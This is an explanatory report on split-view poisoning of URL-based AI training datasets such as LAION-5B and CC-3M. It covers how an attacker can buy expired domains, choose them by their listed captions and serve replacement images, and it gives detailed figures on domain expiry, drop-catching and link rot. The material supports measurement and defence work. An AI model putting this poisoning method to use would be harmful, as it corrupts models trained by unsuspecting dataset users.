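# Expired domains in AI training datasets: how much of the link rot can be bought

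## Why can a stranger come to control part of a published dataset?

A URL-based dataset lists the web addresses (URLs) of training data, each with a caption or label, but doesn't contain the data itself. Several of the largest public collections of captioned images take this form. To train a model on one, people run a program that visits every address and saves whatever comes back. Domain names lapse when nobody pays for them, and whoever registers a lapsed name next decides what its old addresses return. People who download the dataset after that may train on material its makers never saw.

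Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named this split-view poisoning because the dataset's makers saw one view of the data and a later user gets another. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model trained on it goes wrong in a way the attacker chose, for instance by misclassifying one particular picture. Most earlier research assumed that the attacker could already edit the training set. Carlini and colleagues found that, for ten popular datasets, an attacker could gain that access by buying expired domains for a modest sum. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of advice from the US National Security Agency, lists expired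 domains among the upstream problems that can carry through into a trained model.

### Why the makers publish addresses

LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the non-profit research organisation LAION, shows how such a list is made. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted every image tag with alt-text, the short description that a browser shows when a picture fails to load. They downloaded the pictures and scored each pair with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match. Removing the low-scoring pairs cut some 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. LAION then discarded the pictures. For each pair, it released the picture's web address, width and height, the text, the CLIP score and a few automatic tags for watermarks and unsafe content.

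The most obvious reason to publish links instead of images is size. Carlini and colleagues put the images behind LAION-5B at several hundred terabytes, and LAION cites size in the dataset's documentation when it declines to offer an archive. It also doesn't guarantee that the samples will remain available, since they depend on links to the web. LAION estimates that ten machines could download everything in seven days, so a well-equipped user can still collect the images that LAION did not want to host.

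Copyright is also a reason to publish a list of addresses instead of the images themselves. LAION releases its list under a permissive licence, but the images remain under their existing copyright. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as indexes to the internet and adds that any version containing images must be someone else's reconstruction. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) found the same arrangement in DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion samples whose licence covers the table of addresses but not the images. Smaller collections do this too. According to *Theia* (2026), Incidents1M is distributed as a file of labels and addresses because of copyright and bandwidth.

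The privacy argument depends on the same property that split-view poisoning exploits, which is that the holder of an address can change what it returns. Someone who finds their own photograph in LAION-5B can ask the website to delete it, and Schuhmann and colleagues point out that the picture then drops out of the dataset automatically. This works only for future downloads, and Hong and colleagues also object that it leaves the work to people who must first discover that they are in the dataset. It is still a real benefit, but an owner who can withdraw a picture can also swap it for another, unless the person downloading it can check that the content is the original.

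Datasets have continued to be published in this format since 2022. LAION (2024) removed links to suspected child abuse material from the collection and reissued it as Re-LAION-5B, which still pairs text with links and holds about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) built a new subset from Re-LAION-5B. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads for the DataComp family, but that figure counts copies of the tables and is weak evidence of how many people then fetched the images.

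### Two moments in time

Carlini and colleagues describe a URL-based dataset as a set of N pairs (urlᵢ, cᵢ), where urlᵢ is an address and cᵢ is its caption or label. The dataset's makers collected the content of urlᵢ at time tᵢ, and a user downloads it at a later time t′ᵢ. The pair stays the same between those times, but the content at the address can change. A footnote in the paper explains, in programming terms, that practitioners treat the list as a pointer to constant data, although only the pointer is constant.

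A snapshot dataset avoids the gap. Its curator saves the content once, at tᵢ, and every user receives the saved copy. Wikipedia's periodic dumps and Common Crawl's archives work like this. Nobody can alter an existing copy by buying a domain afterwards, although Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot roughly every month, and whoever holds a domain by then supplies its content. (Carlini and colleagues use the terms "distributed" and "centralized" for URL-based and snapshot datasets.)

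Nobody owns a domain name outright. A registrant typically takes one for one or more years, then renews it or lets it go. The registrant controls the registrable domain, such as example.com, and every host name under it, such as img.example.com. The domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to find the server for a name, directs requests for all of these names wherever the current holder chooses. One registration therefore covers every address the dataset lists on that domain.

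Suppose a cyclist posts a photograph at img.example.com/2016/bike.jpg with the alt-text "red touring bicycle", and Common Crawl records the page. A dataset builder extracts the address and the text, downloads the picture at time t, checks that it matches the text, and keeps the row but not the picture. Some years later the cyclist stops paying for the domain, and after a grace period anyone can register it. Until someone does, the address returns nothing, and anyone downloading the dataset gets one picture fewer. Then a stranger registers example.com and sets up a server that answers requests for /2016/bike.jpg with a picture of their own choosing. The row in the dataset hasn't changed, but when a student's program downloads the image at time t′, it receives the stranger's picture and stores it next to the words "red touring bicycle".

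Carlini and colleagues confirmed that people still download these datasets after some of the domains have changed hands. For each of ten datasets, they bought six expired domains, answered every image request with a "not found" error to avoid harming anyone, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains, and if those addresses made up at least half of the visitor's requests there. Even under this strict rule, CC-3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images from 2018, was downloaded at least 29 times a month. About 77% of all traffic to the domains carried a browser signature that is hard-coded into img2dataset, the download tool that LAION recommends.

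### Residual trust

When an expired domain is registered again, the new holder inherits the reputation it built up under the old one. Security researchers knew about this problem long before anyone applied it to training data. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues, 2016) calls this inherited reputation residual trust and measures how it is exploited. One of its cases is an unofficial download site for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. The site's operator moved to a new domain, and the old one expired. Someone unknown to the Debian community registered it while many users' machines still listed it as a source of software. The new holder could in effect offer them updates, and the maintainers had to ask people to remove the entry by hand. Digital signatures gave some protection, though users could ignore the warnings.

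*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) recounts a later case that shows how long such trust can last. An analytics service closed in 2014 and its domain expired. Criminals re-registered the domain to serve code that steals credit card details. A 2022 report found that they had reached more than 40 online shops, whose pages had kept loading a script from the old domain.

Expired domains are routinely resold, and most buyers have presumably never heard of image datasets. Infoblox, a network security company, says that nearly 20% of the new registrations it observed under generic endings such as .com in the first half of 2026 were for expired names that buyers picked up as they were released. But residual trust in a domain is unusually hard to remove when it comes from a published dataset. A shop can delete a reference to the domain from its web page once it learns of the problem, whereas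 thousands of people may hold copies of a dataset's list, and correcting the original doesn't change those copies.

### What the buyer can and cannot do

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little skill and little money, who has the public list of addresses but no inside knowledge of the dataset's makers, the download tool or the users. They also assume that everyone else behaves honestly. The attacker can change what some of the listed addresses return, and the share of the dataset under the attacker's control is the fraction of addresses that can be changed this way.

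The buyer cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list, and cannot add or remove addresses. Much of the earlier poisoning research assumed a stronger attacker, who could often write the caption along with the image. But the buyer can read the captions before paying, so someone who wants to corrupt what a model learns about bicycles can look for lapsed domains whose listed captions mention bicycles. Someone who only wants volume can look for the domains that offer the most addresses per dollar.

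The buyer does not need to guess when someone will download the images. They hold the domain for as long as they keep paying for it, and anyone who downloads from it during that time gets their content. Users who downloaded the images before the purchase are safe, as are those who reuse a copy from before then.

The attack also depends on users not comparing what they download with what the dataset's makers saw. If the list included a fingerprint of each original file and the download tool checked it, the student's program would discard the stranger's picture. Most of the datasets in the study had no such fingerprints for their images, and nearly all the download tools ignored the fingerprints that did exist.

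The model also excludes other ways to gain control of part of a dataset, such as breaking into a website that is still running, pressuring its owner, or tampering with unencrypted traffic on its way to the user. It also excludes owners who might alter their own pictures. Estimates of what expired domains expose therefore cover only the route that requires no crime or accomplice.

### Dead, expired and buyable

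Link rot is the loss of content at an address that once worked. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. *Link-Rot in Web-Sourced Multimedia Datasets* (2023) covered 24 datasets and more than 270 million addresses, and found that over 20% of the content was gone. Content drift is a change in what a working address returns, and its rate can differ widely from that of link rot within one collection. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a study of a university's theses in which 23% of the references had rotted, while drift was about 50%.

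Split-view poisoning is deliberate content drift, and it would be hard to spot among the many innocent changes. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with some 400 million pairs, as released in November 2021 with their own download of April 2022. They counted 175 million modified images, and by August the figure was 183 million. Oddly, nearly all of the change appeared in the first five months, and part of the April figure may come from differences in how the two parties processed the files. The researchers looked at a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and none appeared malicious. Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the paper, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets around half the images no longer match the original after a year, for ordinary reasons such as a website redesign.

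None of these figures gives the share that a stranger could buy. For that, it is necessary to keep three counts apart.

A dead link is an address that no longer returns its content. Usually the domain still has a holder, but someone has deleted the file or reorganised the site, or the server blocks automated visitors. *Theia* names both deleted content and blocked automated access as obstacles to retrieving Incidents1M. An attacker can't buy these domains from a registrar because they are already registered.

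Carlini and colleagues call a domain expired when the DNS has no record of it and returns NXDOMAIN, meaning that the name does not exist. This is evidence that the registration has lapsed, but it does not show that anyone can register the name, because the former holder may still have the right to renew. Lever and colleagues explain in a footnote that NXDOMAIN shows only that records are missing, so they had to query the registry through a reseller's account to learn whether a name was free.

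A domain is buyable if it has expired and a registrar will sell it at an ordinary price. Carlini and colleagues exclude names that a registrar advertises but a squatter already owns, since buying those tends to be slow and expensive.

Suppose a list has 1,000 addresses and 250 of them fail. The dead share is then 25%. If 15 of those 250 are on domains that return NXDOMAIN, the expired share is 1.5%. If a registrar offers the domains of nine of those 15 for sale, the buyable share is 0.9%. All three percentages count addresses rather than domains, so one expired photo host can add more to them than hundreds of expired personal sites.

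The counts can also miss lapsed domains that someone has since bought. Once the new owner puts a server behind the domain, its addresses may start to work again and drop out of all three categories. In CC-3M, Carlini and colleagues found a domain bought by a squatter that returned an advertisement for every image request. A download program that only checks whether an image arrives would treat those addresses as working.

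## What happens to a domain after it expires?

A lapsed .com name can take up to 80 days to reach the open market, and it may still work for about half of that time. A registrar and a registry both handle the name during this period. Registrars such as GoDaddy sell names to the public and record the sales with the registry, which runs everything under one ending (Verisign runs .com). ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, sets minimum terms for generic endings such as .com, .net and .org. The table below combines ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, last updated in 2024, with findings on how registrars behave in practice from *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017).

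| Stage | Length | Does the name resolve? | Who can obtain it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar's grace period | up to 45 days | often, to the old site or a notice from the registrar | the old holder, or the winner of a registrar's auction | renewal fee, sometimes with a surcharge, or the winning bid |
| Redemption | 30 days | no | only the old holder | restoration fee, often plus renewal |
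| Pending deletion | 5 days | no | nobody | none, though drop-catching services take orders |
| Moment of release | seconds | no | in practice, drop-catching services | several times the list price, or an auction |
| Open stock | until someone registers it | no | anyone | list price |
| Held by a reseller | until sold or dropped | usually, to advertising or a "for sale" page | whoever meets the asking price | whatever the reseller asks |

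### From expiry to release

The registrar must warn the holder about a month before the domain expires, again about a week before, and once more within five days afterward. If the holder doesn't renew, the registry extends the registration by a year and gives the registrar up to 45 days to cancel the extension without paying for it. The registrar therefore has the name for free during this period and can try to sell it.

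Registrars' practices vary considerably. In 2017, Gandi let customers renew at the normal fee for the full 45 days, while GoDaddy added a late fee from day 19 and opened an auction on day 26. Unless the old holder renews, the auction winner takes over the existing registration, and the public record keeps its original creation date. The old holder receives none of the auction money. In a report on its enforcement work, ICANN (2022) lists grace-period rules and aftermarket sales among the things that confuse holders and delay their response.

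If the cyclist's registration of example.com expires on 1 March and the registrar deletes it on 13 April, the photograph may keep loading until 5 April, because ICANN requires the registrar to cut the old connection only for the last eight days in which the cyclist can renew. The registrar may send visitors to its own page instead, if that page says the registration has expired and explains how to renew it. From 13 April the registry keeps the name out of the DNS, and anyone who looks it up gets NXDOMAIN. The cyclist can still recover the name for 30 days, but at a higher fee. One registrar, MainReg, sets that fee at $150 in its *Expired Registration Recovery Policy (ERRP)*, possibly plus the renewal charge. On 13 May the name enters pending deletion, and on 18 May, 78 days after it expired, anyone can register it.

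A buyer can't tell from the expiry date alone when a name will become available, because the registrar may delete it at any time after expiry. *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) found that new registrations began to climb around day 35 after expiry, which is consistent with registrars skipping the grace period. The steepest rise came on days 78 and 79. No-IP gives its customers a 30-day grace period and puts release at about day 65, according to its page *My Domain is in the Redemption Period, What is This?* Some names become available even sooner, because owners and registrars often delete domains before they expire, as Barron, Miramirkhani and Nikiforakis found.

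ICANN's recovery policy does not cover country-code endings such as .uk or .nl, whose registries write their own rules. Some allow less time for recovery or have no redemption period, according to Infoblox. Others have rules much like .com's, but a site may go offline sooner. Under Melbourne IT's *Deletion and auto-renewal policy*, a .us name stops working on the day it expires, although its holder then has 40 days to renew and another 30 for redemption. A program that downloads images could lose a picture on a .us domain weeks before one on a .com domain that expired the same day.

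For at least 35 days, a .com name returns NXDOMAIN, the DNS answer that counts as expired, while no registrar can sell it to a stranger. In the summer of 2016, about 76,000 .com names reached deletion on a typical day, which implies that about 2.7 million were in this state at any time. They are probably only a small part of the expired names in an old dataset, because a name leaves these two stages after five weeks but can then stay unregistered for years. A name can also return NXDOMAIN while somebody holds it. The registry puts a name in the DNS only if it has at least one name server, the machine that answers queries about it, and some holders never set one up.

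### The race at release

Drop-catching means registering a domain as soon as it is released after expiry. Verisign publishes a list of the .com names due for deletion over the next five days. It starts each day's deletions at 2 pm US Eastern time and deletes the names one by one over about an hour. Whoever sends the first request to arrive after a name is deleted gets the name, so drop-catching services flood the registry with requests around the expected time, and nearly all of these requests fail. Lauinger and colleagues found success rates of 0.05% for some drop-catching registrars, compared with 99.3% for an ordinary one.

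Each accredited registrar may send only a limited number of requests, so drop-catch services own many registrars. By February 2017, three services controlled 75% of all accredited registrars, and each accreditation cost more than $4,000 a year. Customers cover this expense through higher prices. A drop-caught .com name could cost $60 to $80, when a regular registration cost around $15 a year. If several customers had ordered the same name, the service held an auction. Most auctions at DropCatch, the largest service, stayed near the starting price, but 3.9% of those for .com names passed $1,000.

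To measure how often new holders register deleted names, Lauinger and colleagues collected the published lists of expiring names for four weeks in 2016, then checked the registration records every two weeks until December. New holders registered 10.1% of the deleted .com names on the day of deletion and another 5% over about the next month. The same-day share was lower for smaller top-level domains, at 4.7% for .org and 1.8% for .biz.

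The 2016 records gave only a date for .com, so the researchers couldn't separate names caught in the race from names registered later that day. Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018), in *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, repeated the measurement with records precise to the second. They followed 4.6 million .com names over eight weeks and found that Verisign deleted them roughly in the order of their last update, which let them estimate the earliest moment each name could be registered again. Buyers took only 11.2% of the names on the day of deletion, and 9.5% with a delay of zero seconds. The remaining same-day buyers could often avoid the specialists' fees.

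### How many names change hands

ICANN's registry reports for August 2016 show 2.2 million deletions among 131 million .com names, or 1.7% in one month, a rate of more than 20% a year. The renewal rate must have been somewhat below 80%, since some holders had paid for several years and had no renewal due. These figures cover all .com names, including many that never carried a website. Names that hosted pictures for years probably lapse less often.

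What becomes of the lapsed names over a longer period is the subject of the 2016 study, which used the registries' daily lists of active names to spot those that had just disappeared. The researchers tracked 7.4 million of them under five generic endings between August 2015 and June 2016. For each name they defined T as the number of days from the old expiry date to the new creation date, and estimated

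S(t) = Pr[T > t],

the probability that nobody has registered the name again t days after expiry. They had watched some names for ten months and others for only three, so a simple percentage would have been misleading. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator instead. At each point in time it takes the names that are still unregistered and still under observation, works out what fraction of them stays unregistered, and multiplies these fractions together. For .com, S(300) came out at about 0.8. In other words, some 20% of lapsed names had a new registration within 300 days of expiry. About as many of these registrations fell in the first 80 days as in the following 270. The estimate leaves out names that registrars sold at auction before deletion, because those never drop out of the registry.

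The most recent figures come from Infoblox, which sells security products and has a commercial interest in old domains looking dangerous. In the first half of 2026, it counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day, 50,400 of them under generic top-level domains. Expired names made up about a fifth of all new registrations, but 24.5% for .com and nearly 30% for .net and .xyz. Infoblox counts a re-registration when a domain it has seen before appears with a new creation date. This method misses names sold before deletion and many names under country-code registries that don't publish creation dates, so the true number of lapsed names changing hands is probably higher.

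An outside figure supports Infoblox's count of 50,400 a day. MacFie (2026), summarizing a report by the research firm Interisle, puts new registrations under generic domain endings at nearly 85 million in 2025, or about 233,000 a day. Infoblox's count would be 22% of that.

### Who buys them

Much of the demand for expired domains comes from resellers. Once a reseller buys a domain, it no longer looks expired, because it usually resolves to a parking page with only advertisements or an offer to sell. Resale prices have little to do with the cost of registration. Infoblox once forgot to renew one of its domains, and the new owner asked $40,000 for it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen above $52,000.

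SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable*, a comment from the registry of the Dutch ending .nl, calls drop-catching legitimate and usually honest. A small sample from the 2017 study fits that view. Of 50 drop-caught domains that Lauinger and colleagues checked six months after re-registration, 23 were parked, nine advertised online casinos and one was malicious. But parking may have become more dangerous. In December 2025 Krebs on Security reported on a study in which the vast majority of parked domains served malicious content. That study also covered misspellings of popular sites, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

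Some criminals now spend heavily on expired domains. Infoblox describes a group it calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains and uses them to stream pirated football, promote gambling and control malware remotely. Some are cheap new names that imitate the group's own brands. The rest are expired domains with a history, including those of a French football club and a Brazilian community bank. The group buys these mainly through auctions at GoDaddy and DropCatch. Half of the purchases that Infoblox could date were in use within about five days.

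Infoblox estimates that the group has spent more than $7 million on expired domains. It confirmed about $430,000 in purchases, covering roughly 160 domains at an average of about $2,700 each, and extrapolated the rest. The estimated total is too high if prices were easier to find for the expensive domains, but the average still shows the kind of price an ordinary buyer has to compete with when a domain with visible value lapses.

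Other buyers could use an expired domain to take over internet addresses. According to *The Abandoned Side of the Internet* (2014), 214 expired domains found in Europe's register of internet addresses controlled 773 blocks of 256 addresses each. Whoever bought one of these domains could receive email meant for the network's registered contact and use it to take over the block. About 90% of the affected resources were still in use.

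Thottungal Valapu, Jonker, Sommese and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, studied the same weakness in Maven Central, a public store of Java software. Anyone who proves control of a domain may publish packages under its name, and Maven Central doesn't check again. For 15% of these names, the domain had since expired or changed owners. The researchers found 214 names with new packages published after someone had re-registered the domain, though this alone doesn't show that the packages were harmful. They found no outdated claims of control in one of the other systems they examined, which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets and checks control at every use. A URL-based dataset is more like Maven Central, because its makers looked at each address once.

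### What remains at list price

Names with visible value sell first. In the 2017 data, more than 80% of deleted .com names with over 100,000 reported visitors had a new holder on the day of deletion, compared with 50% of names with 10,000 to 100,000 visitors and 5% of those with fewer than 1,000. Age also matters. In the 2016 study, a name held for nine years or more was about three times as likely to find a new holder as one dropped after a year.

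The domains available at list price are therefore the ones other buyers have passed over. This probably makes it harder to control a large part of an image dataset. A lapsed photo host whose pictures appear on thousands of web pages still receives requests from all of them, so it is likely to attract a drop-catching service before it becomes available at list price. Smaller sites, each with only a few pictures in the dataset, are more likely to remain.

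However, the sorting is far from perfect. Resellers look for traffic, age and memorable names, and none of the studies suggests that they count how often a domain occurs in a training dataset. Valuable names can also go unnoticed for a long time. Infoblox describes a marketing start-up whose content-delivery domain expired after a larger company bought the business. Major media sites kept requesting files from the domain, and for years the requests went unanswered. In February 2026, a criminal group registered it and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

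## How much of a dataset's link rot comes from expired domains?

In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M), roughly one missing image in twelve was on an expired domain. Most of the rest were on domains that were still registered. The published figures for other large image datasets allow only rougher estimates or upper limits.

### Why a download fails

A download program looks up a server in the DNS, connects to it and requests the file. The server returns a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". The download can fail at any of these steps, but only one of the causes below makes the domain available for a stranger to register.

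| Cause | What the program usually receives | Could a stranger register the domain? |
|---|---|---|
| The site deleted or moved the file | 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone") | no, it has a holder |
| The site blocks automated visitors or limits their requests | 403 ("forbidden") or 429 ("too many requests") | no, it has a holder |
| The server is down or overloaded | a code from 500 upwards, a timeout or a failed connection | no, unless the registration lapses too |
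| Somebody holds the name, but it doesn't resolve | NXDOMAIN or another DNS error | no, though it may be on its way to deletion |
| Nobody holds the name | NXDOMAIN | yes |
| A new holder has re-registered the name | often 200, with a page or a picture | no, somebody already has |

You can't tell from a download log whether a host returns NXDOMAIN because its domain is awaiting deletion or because the domain's holder has retired that host. If the holder of example.com removes img.example.com from the DNS but keeps example.com, looking up the old image host returns NXDOMAIN even though there is no expired domain to buy.

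Blocking seems to be a growing cause of failure. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) keep their own copies of the 12.4 million images in *Public Domain 12M*, partly because outside links are so unreliable. They mention Flickr's new limits on access to openly licensed pictures, and websites that have tightened robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid. They also cite a finding that up to 45% of previously accessible content in major datasets became restricted between August 2023 and January 2024. That figure can't be added to the dead links, because a request not to crawl stops only programs that obey it. Hong and colleagues found that the standard download tool for DataComp CommonPool ignores robots.txt, although it respects a similar instruction attached to individual images. Some pictures that gave the tool a "forbidden" error opened normally when the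 researchers tried them by hand.

A re-registered domain is the hardest case to spot because its addresses may return HTTP status code 200 (success) again. If the new holder sends a web page, a program that tries to open the file as an image will discard it. *Theia* describes a similar safeguard against web pages disguised as images. But an advertisement that is an image passes both the status code check and the image check, and the squatter's advertisement in CC-3M may have been one.

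Conversely, links lost to expired domains can be mistaken for deleted files. Carlini and colleagues returned a 404 for image requests to the domains they bought, so anyone who downloaded the datasets at the time would have recorded those links as deleted files on working sites.

### How much goes missing

The 38% figure for web pages from 2013 comes from *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024). They sampled about 90,000 pages a year from Common Crawl's archives for 2013 to 2023 and tried each page again in autumn 2023. They counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine error codes or no valid code. The nine did not include 403 or 429, so pages that blocked the checking program counted as accessible. They also did not count a page as gone if only its content had changed. The estimate of loss is therefore cautious,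 but it covers only pages, and the images on a page can disappear while the page stays online.

Much of the loss came early. By October 2023, 8% of the pages archived that year were already gone, compared with 22% of those from 2021 and 38% of those from 2013.

The studies of image datasets use a looser test and check only whether the image could be downloaded. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) needed images from LAION-5B to test whether one can tell which images a model was trained on. They reported the dead links as a limitation but did not sort them by cause. They also thought it unlikely, though possible, that a link that was dead when the model was trained had since started working again. This can happen when someone re-registers an expired domain.

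Hong and colleagues tried to download a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool images in April 2025. The dataset's makers had fetched all of them by March 2023, so every failure either arose within about two years or came from the second download itself. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) gives counts for CommonPool releases of 12.8 million and 128 million addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives the newest large figure, from a crawl that had tried 371.8 million DataComp addresses by 3 April 2026.

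| Collection | Date of check | What counted as lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages archived in 2013 (Chapekis and colleagues) | autumn 2023 | one of nine error codes, or no valid code | 38% |
| Web pages archived 2013–2023 (Chapekis and colleagues) | autumn 2023 | the same | 25% |
| Sample of LAION-5B (Dubiński and colleagues) | 2023 | image could not be downloaded | about 10% |
| CC-3M (Carlini and colleagues) | 2023 | image no longer online | about 12% |
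| CommonPool, 12.8 million addresses (Hong and colleagues) | April 2025 | download failed | 21.4% |
| CommonPool, 128 million addresses (*How Do Data Owners Say No?*) | published November 2025 | image not downloadable | about 23% |
| DataComp crawl (*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*) | April 2026 | file not fetched | 23.9% |

The last three rows suggest a slow further loss since 2025, although the samples and download settings differ. Oddly, CC-3M lost only 12% in five years, while CommonPool lost 21% in two. Blocking explains at most part of the gap, because "forbidden" errors made up 19% of CommonPool's failures, or about four percentage points of the sample. Differences in retries and time limits may explain some of the rest.

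Loss rates also depend on whether they include images that were downloaded but then discarded. In the 2026 crawl, only 39.6% of the addresses produced a usable image, mainly because the project discarded pictures whose shorter side was under 256 pixels. Counting the other 60% as link rot would overstate it by a factor of two and a half.

### Lost files and lost sites

A lost page is useful to a domain buyer only if the whole site has gone. In the Pew study, 16% of sampled pages had disappeared from domains that still worked, and another 9% were on root domains that no longer worked. Dead sites thus account for just over a third of the lost pages. Expired domains must account for less, because a root domain also stops working when its holder switches off the server but keeps paying for the name.

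The same split looks worse for CommonPool, where 1.5 million of the 2.7 million failed addresses (56%) were on sites that delivered nothing. The other 1.2 million were on domains that delivered other images, so those domains had a holder. Some of the sites that delivered nothing still work but keep the crawler out, although Hong and colleagues describe these sites as no longer available. The largest, with 0.4% of the sample, shows a login page, and "forbidden" was the most common error among the five largest.

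Sampling also inflates the figure. The 12.8 million addresses are a random thousandth of CommonPool, so many small sites will have only one picture in the sample. If the owner deletes that picture, the whole site appears dead. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such sites may still have working images elsewhere in the full dataset.

The error messages give a tighter limit. Broken or dead links made up 35.4% of the failures and "forbidden" errors 19.0%. The next most common error was "Service Not Known", which resembles the message a Linux program prints when it can't find a name in the DNS. It therefore accounts for at most 19% of the failures, or about 4% of the sample. Most expired domains should fall under this heading, along with registered names that don't resolve. The limit is approximate because the researchers merged similar messages by hand and some failures may have come from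 their own connection.

They also checked whether the failed addresses were older than the others, as one might expect if neglected sites were the main problem. They looked up the earliest copy of 1,000 failed and 1,000 successful addresses in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and the dates had roughly similar distributions. This evidence is weak because the archive had records for fewer than a quarter of the addresses in either group, but it doesn't support the idea that old, abandoned domains cause most of the loss.

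Large hosts probably explain much of the difference between dead links and expired domains. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* counts 47.7 million accessible images in the English part of the 128-million release, and 21.5 million of them (45%) are on 50 domains. A busy photo service or online shop adds to the link rot by removing pictures every day, but its domain registration is among the least likely to lapse, so a domain buyer gains nothing from those dead links.

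### Conceptual Captions 3M

CC-3M allows a direct estimate because Carlini and colleagues had the original image files from 2018. When they downloaded the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online and about 0.4 million were missing.

In a separate 2022 test, repeated DNS lookups showed that 1.04% of CC-3M's addresses were on expired domains. That is about 34,000 of its 3.3 million images, equivalent to 8.6% of the 0.4 million that were missing.

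Carlini and colleagues estimate that a buyer with $1,000 could control at least 0.08% of the addresses in CC-3M, which is about 2,600 images and under 1% of the missing ones. The share that a buyer with no budget limit could control lies somewhere between this and the share on expired domains, so even unlimited spending at a registrar would have reached no more than about a twelfth of the lost images.

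These ratios are arithmetic on rounded figures from different dates, and Carlini and colleagues do not calculate them. The number of missing images is a small difference between two large numbers, each rounded to the nearest 0.1 million, so it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 million. The expired share would then range from about one in nine to one in fifteen. The dates also matter, since some domains that had expired in 2022 may have had a new holder by the 2023 download, and others will have lapsed in between.

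For LAION-5B, expired domains would account for an even smaller share of the loss, about 3%. This estimate divides the 0.29% of the English-language section that Carlini and colleagues found on expired domains by the 10% of links that Dubiński and colleagues found dead. But the two samples match poorly, because Dubiński and colleagues used only images with high scores for visual appeal and took some of them from the part of LAION-5B with captions in other languages.

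Both calculations cover only domains that were still unregistered when checked, so they leave out lapsed domains that someone had already bought. The ratio is a reasonable measure of what the next buyer could register, but it understates how many domains have changed hands since the dataset appeared.

### Pictures that changed

Replaced pictures in CC-3M would be among the images that still load but no longer match the original. Of the 2.9 million images online in 2023, only 1.1 million had the same cryptographic hash as in 2018. The other 1.8 million had changed, more than four times the number missing. Many of them probably look the same as before, since recompressing or resizing a picture changes its hash. This is also why hash checks discard so many harmless images.

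For LAION-400M, nobody had kept the original files, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't compare hashes. They did have the original embeddings, the lists of numbers by which CLIP represents each picture. For an old embedding a and a new one b, they calculated the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction, and they counted an image as modified if the result fell below 0.99. The 175 million modified images of April 2022 and the 183 million of August both come from this test. They amount to 43% and 45% of the dataset.

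The threshold is strict enough that a different crop or a lower resolution may cross it, so the test probably counts as modified many pictures that a person would call unchanged. By August, 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains had at least one modified image. Domain sales could not plausibly account for changes on three quarters of all domains, so ordinary website maintenance must have caused nearly all of them.

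To find purchased domains, Carlini and colleagues looked for ones with both modified images and a new purchase date in the registration records. In CC-3M, they searched only domains with more than ten images. When they compared images by visual similarity, only the squatter's domain met both conditions. Comparing hashes added two more, but both still belonged to their original owners. Their DNS records had lapsed temporarily, and their images had been re-encoded. These two cases show that an expired domain can return to its old holder. The search left out domains with fewer images, which are the most likely to become available for purchase unnoticed.

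Documents also change over time. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection from German academic websites whose users must download the documents again from their sources. In a test on 3 August 2026, 56% of the PDFs that arrived were identical to the archived files. These made up 23% of all the PDFs sampled, which implies that only about 41% of the sample arrived. Some downloads failed because the test followed cautious rules on robots.txt, request rates and file sizes. The extracted text exactly matched the stored text for just 8% of the PDFs, compared with the 23% that had an identical file, so the extraction step must have produced different text from some unchanged files. Processing on the user's own computer can therefore make two versions of a dataset differ, and it may also explain some of LAION-400M's modified images.

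### What registration records can settle

Looking up the registration of each failing domain seems a more direct way to count how many have expired. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (Carlin and Rainer, 2025) reports an attempt at this on a list of publicly funded research software. Of 6,661 web addresses requested in February 2025, 4,974 returned a success code. Of the 1,687 failures, 34% were 404 errors and 17% were "forbidden" errors, close to the proportions in CommonPool even though the two collections have little in common.

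Another 401 addresses, 24% of the failures, returned no status code, only a failed connection or a timeout. These are the most likely to involve a lapsed domain. The researchers looked up these addresses' 191 domains in WHOIS, the public record of who has registered a name and until when. Two registrations had expired and 44 were current. The lookup gave an error for the other 145, because either there was no record or the record had no expiry date.

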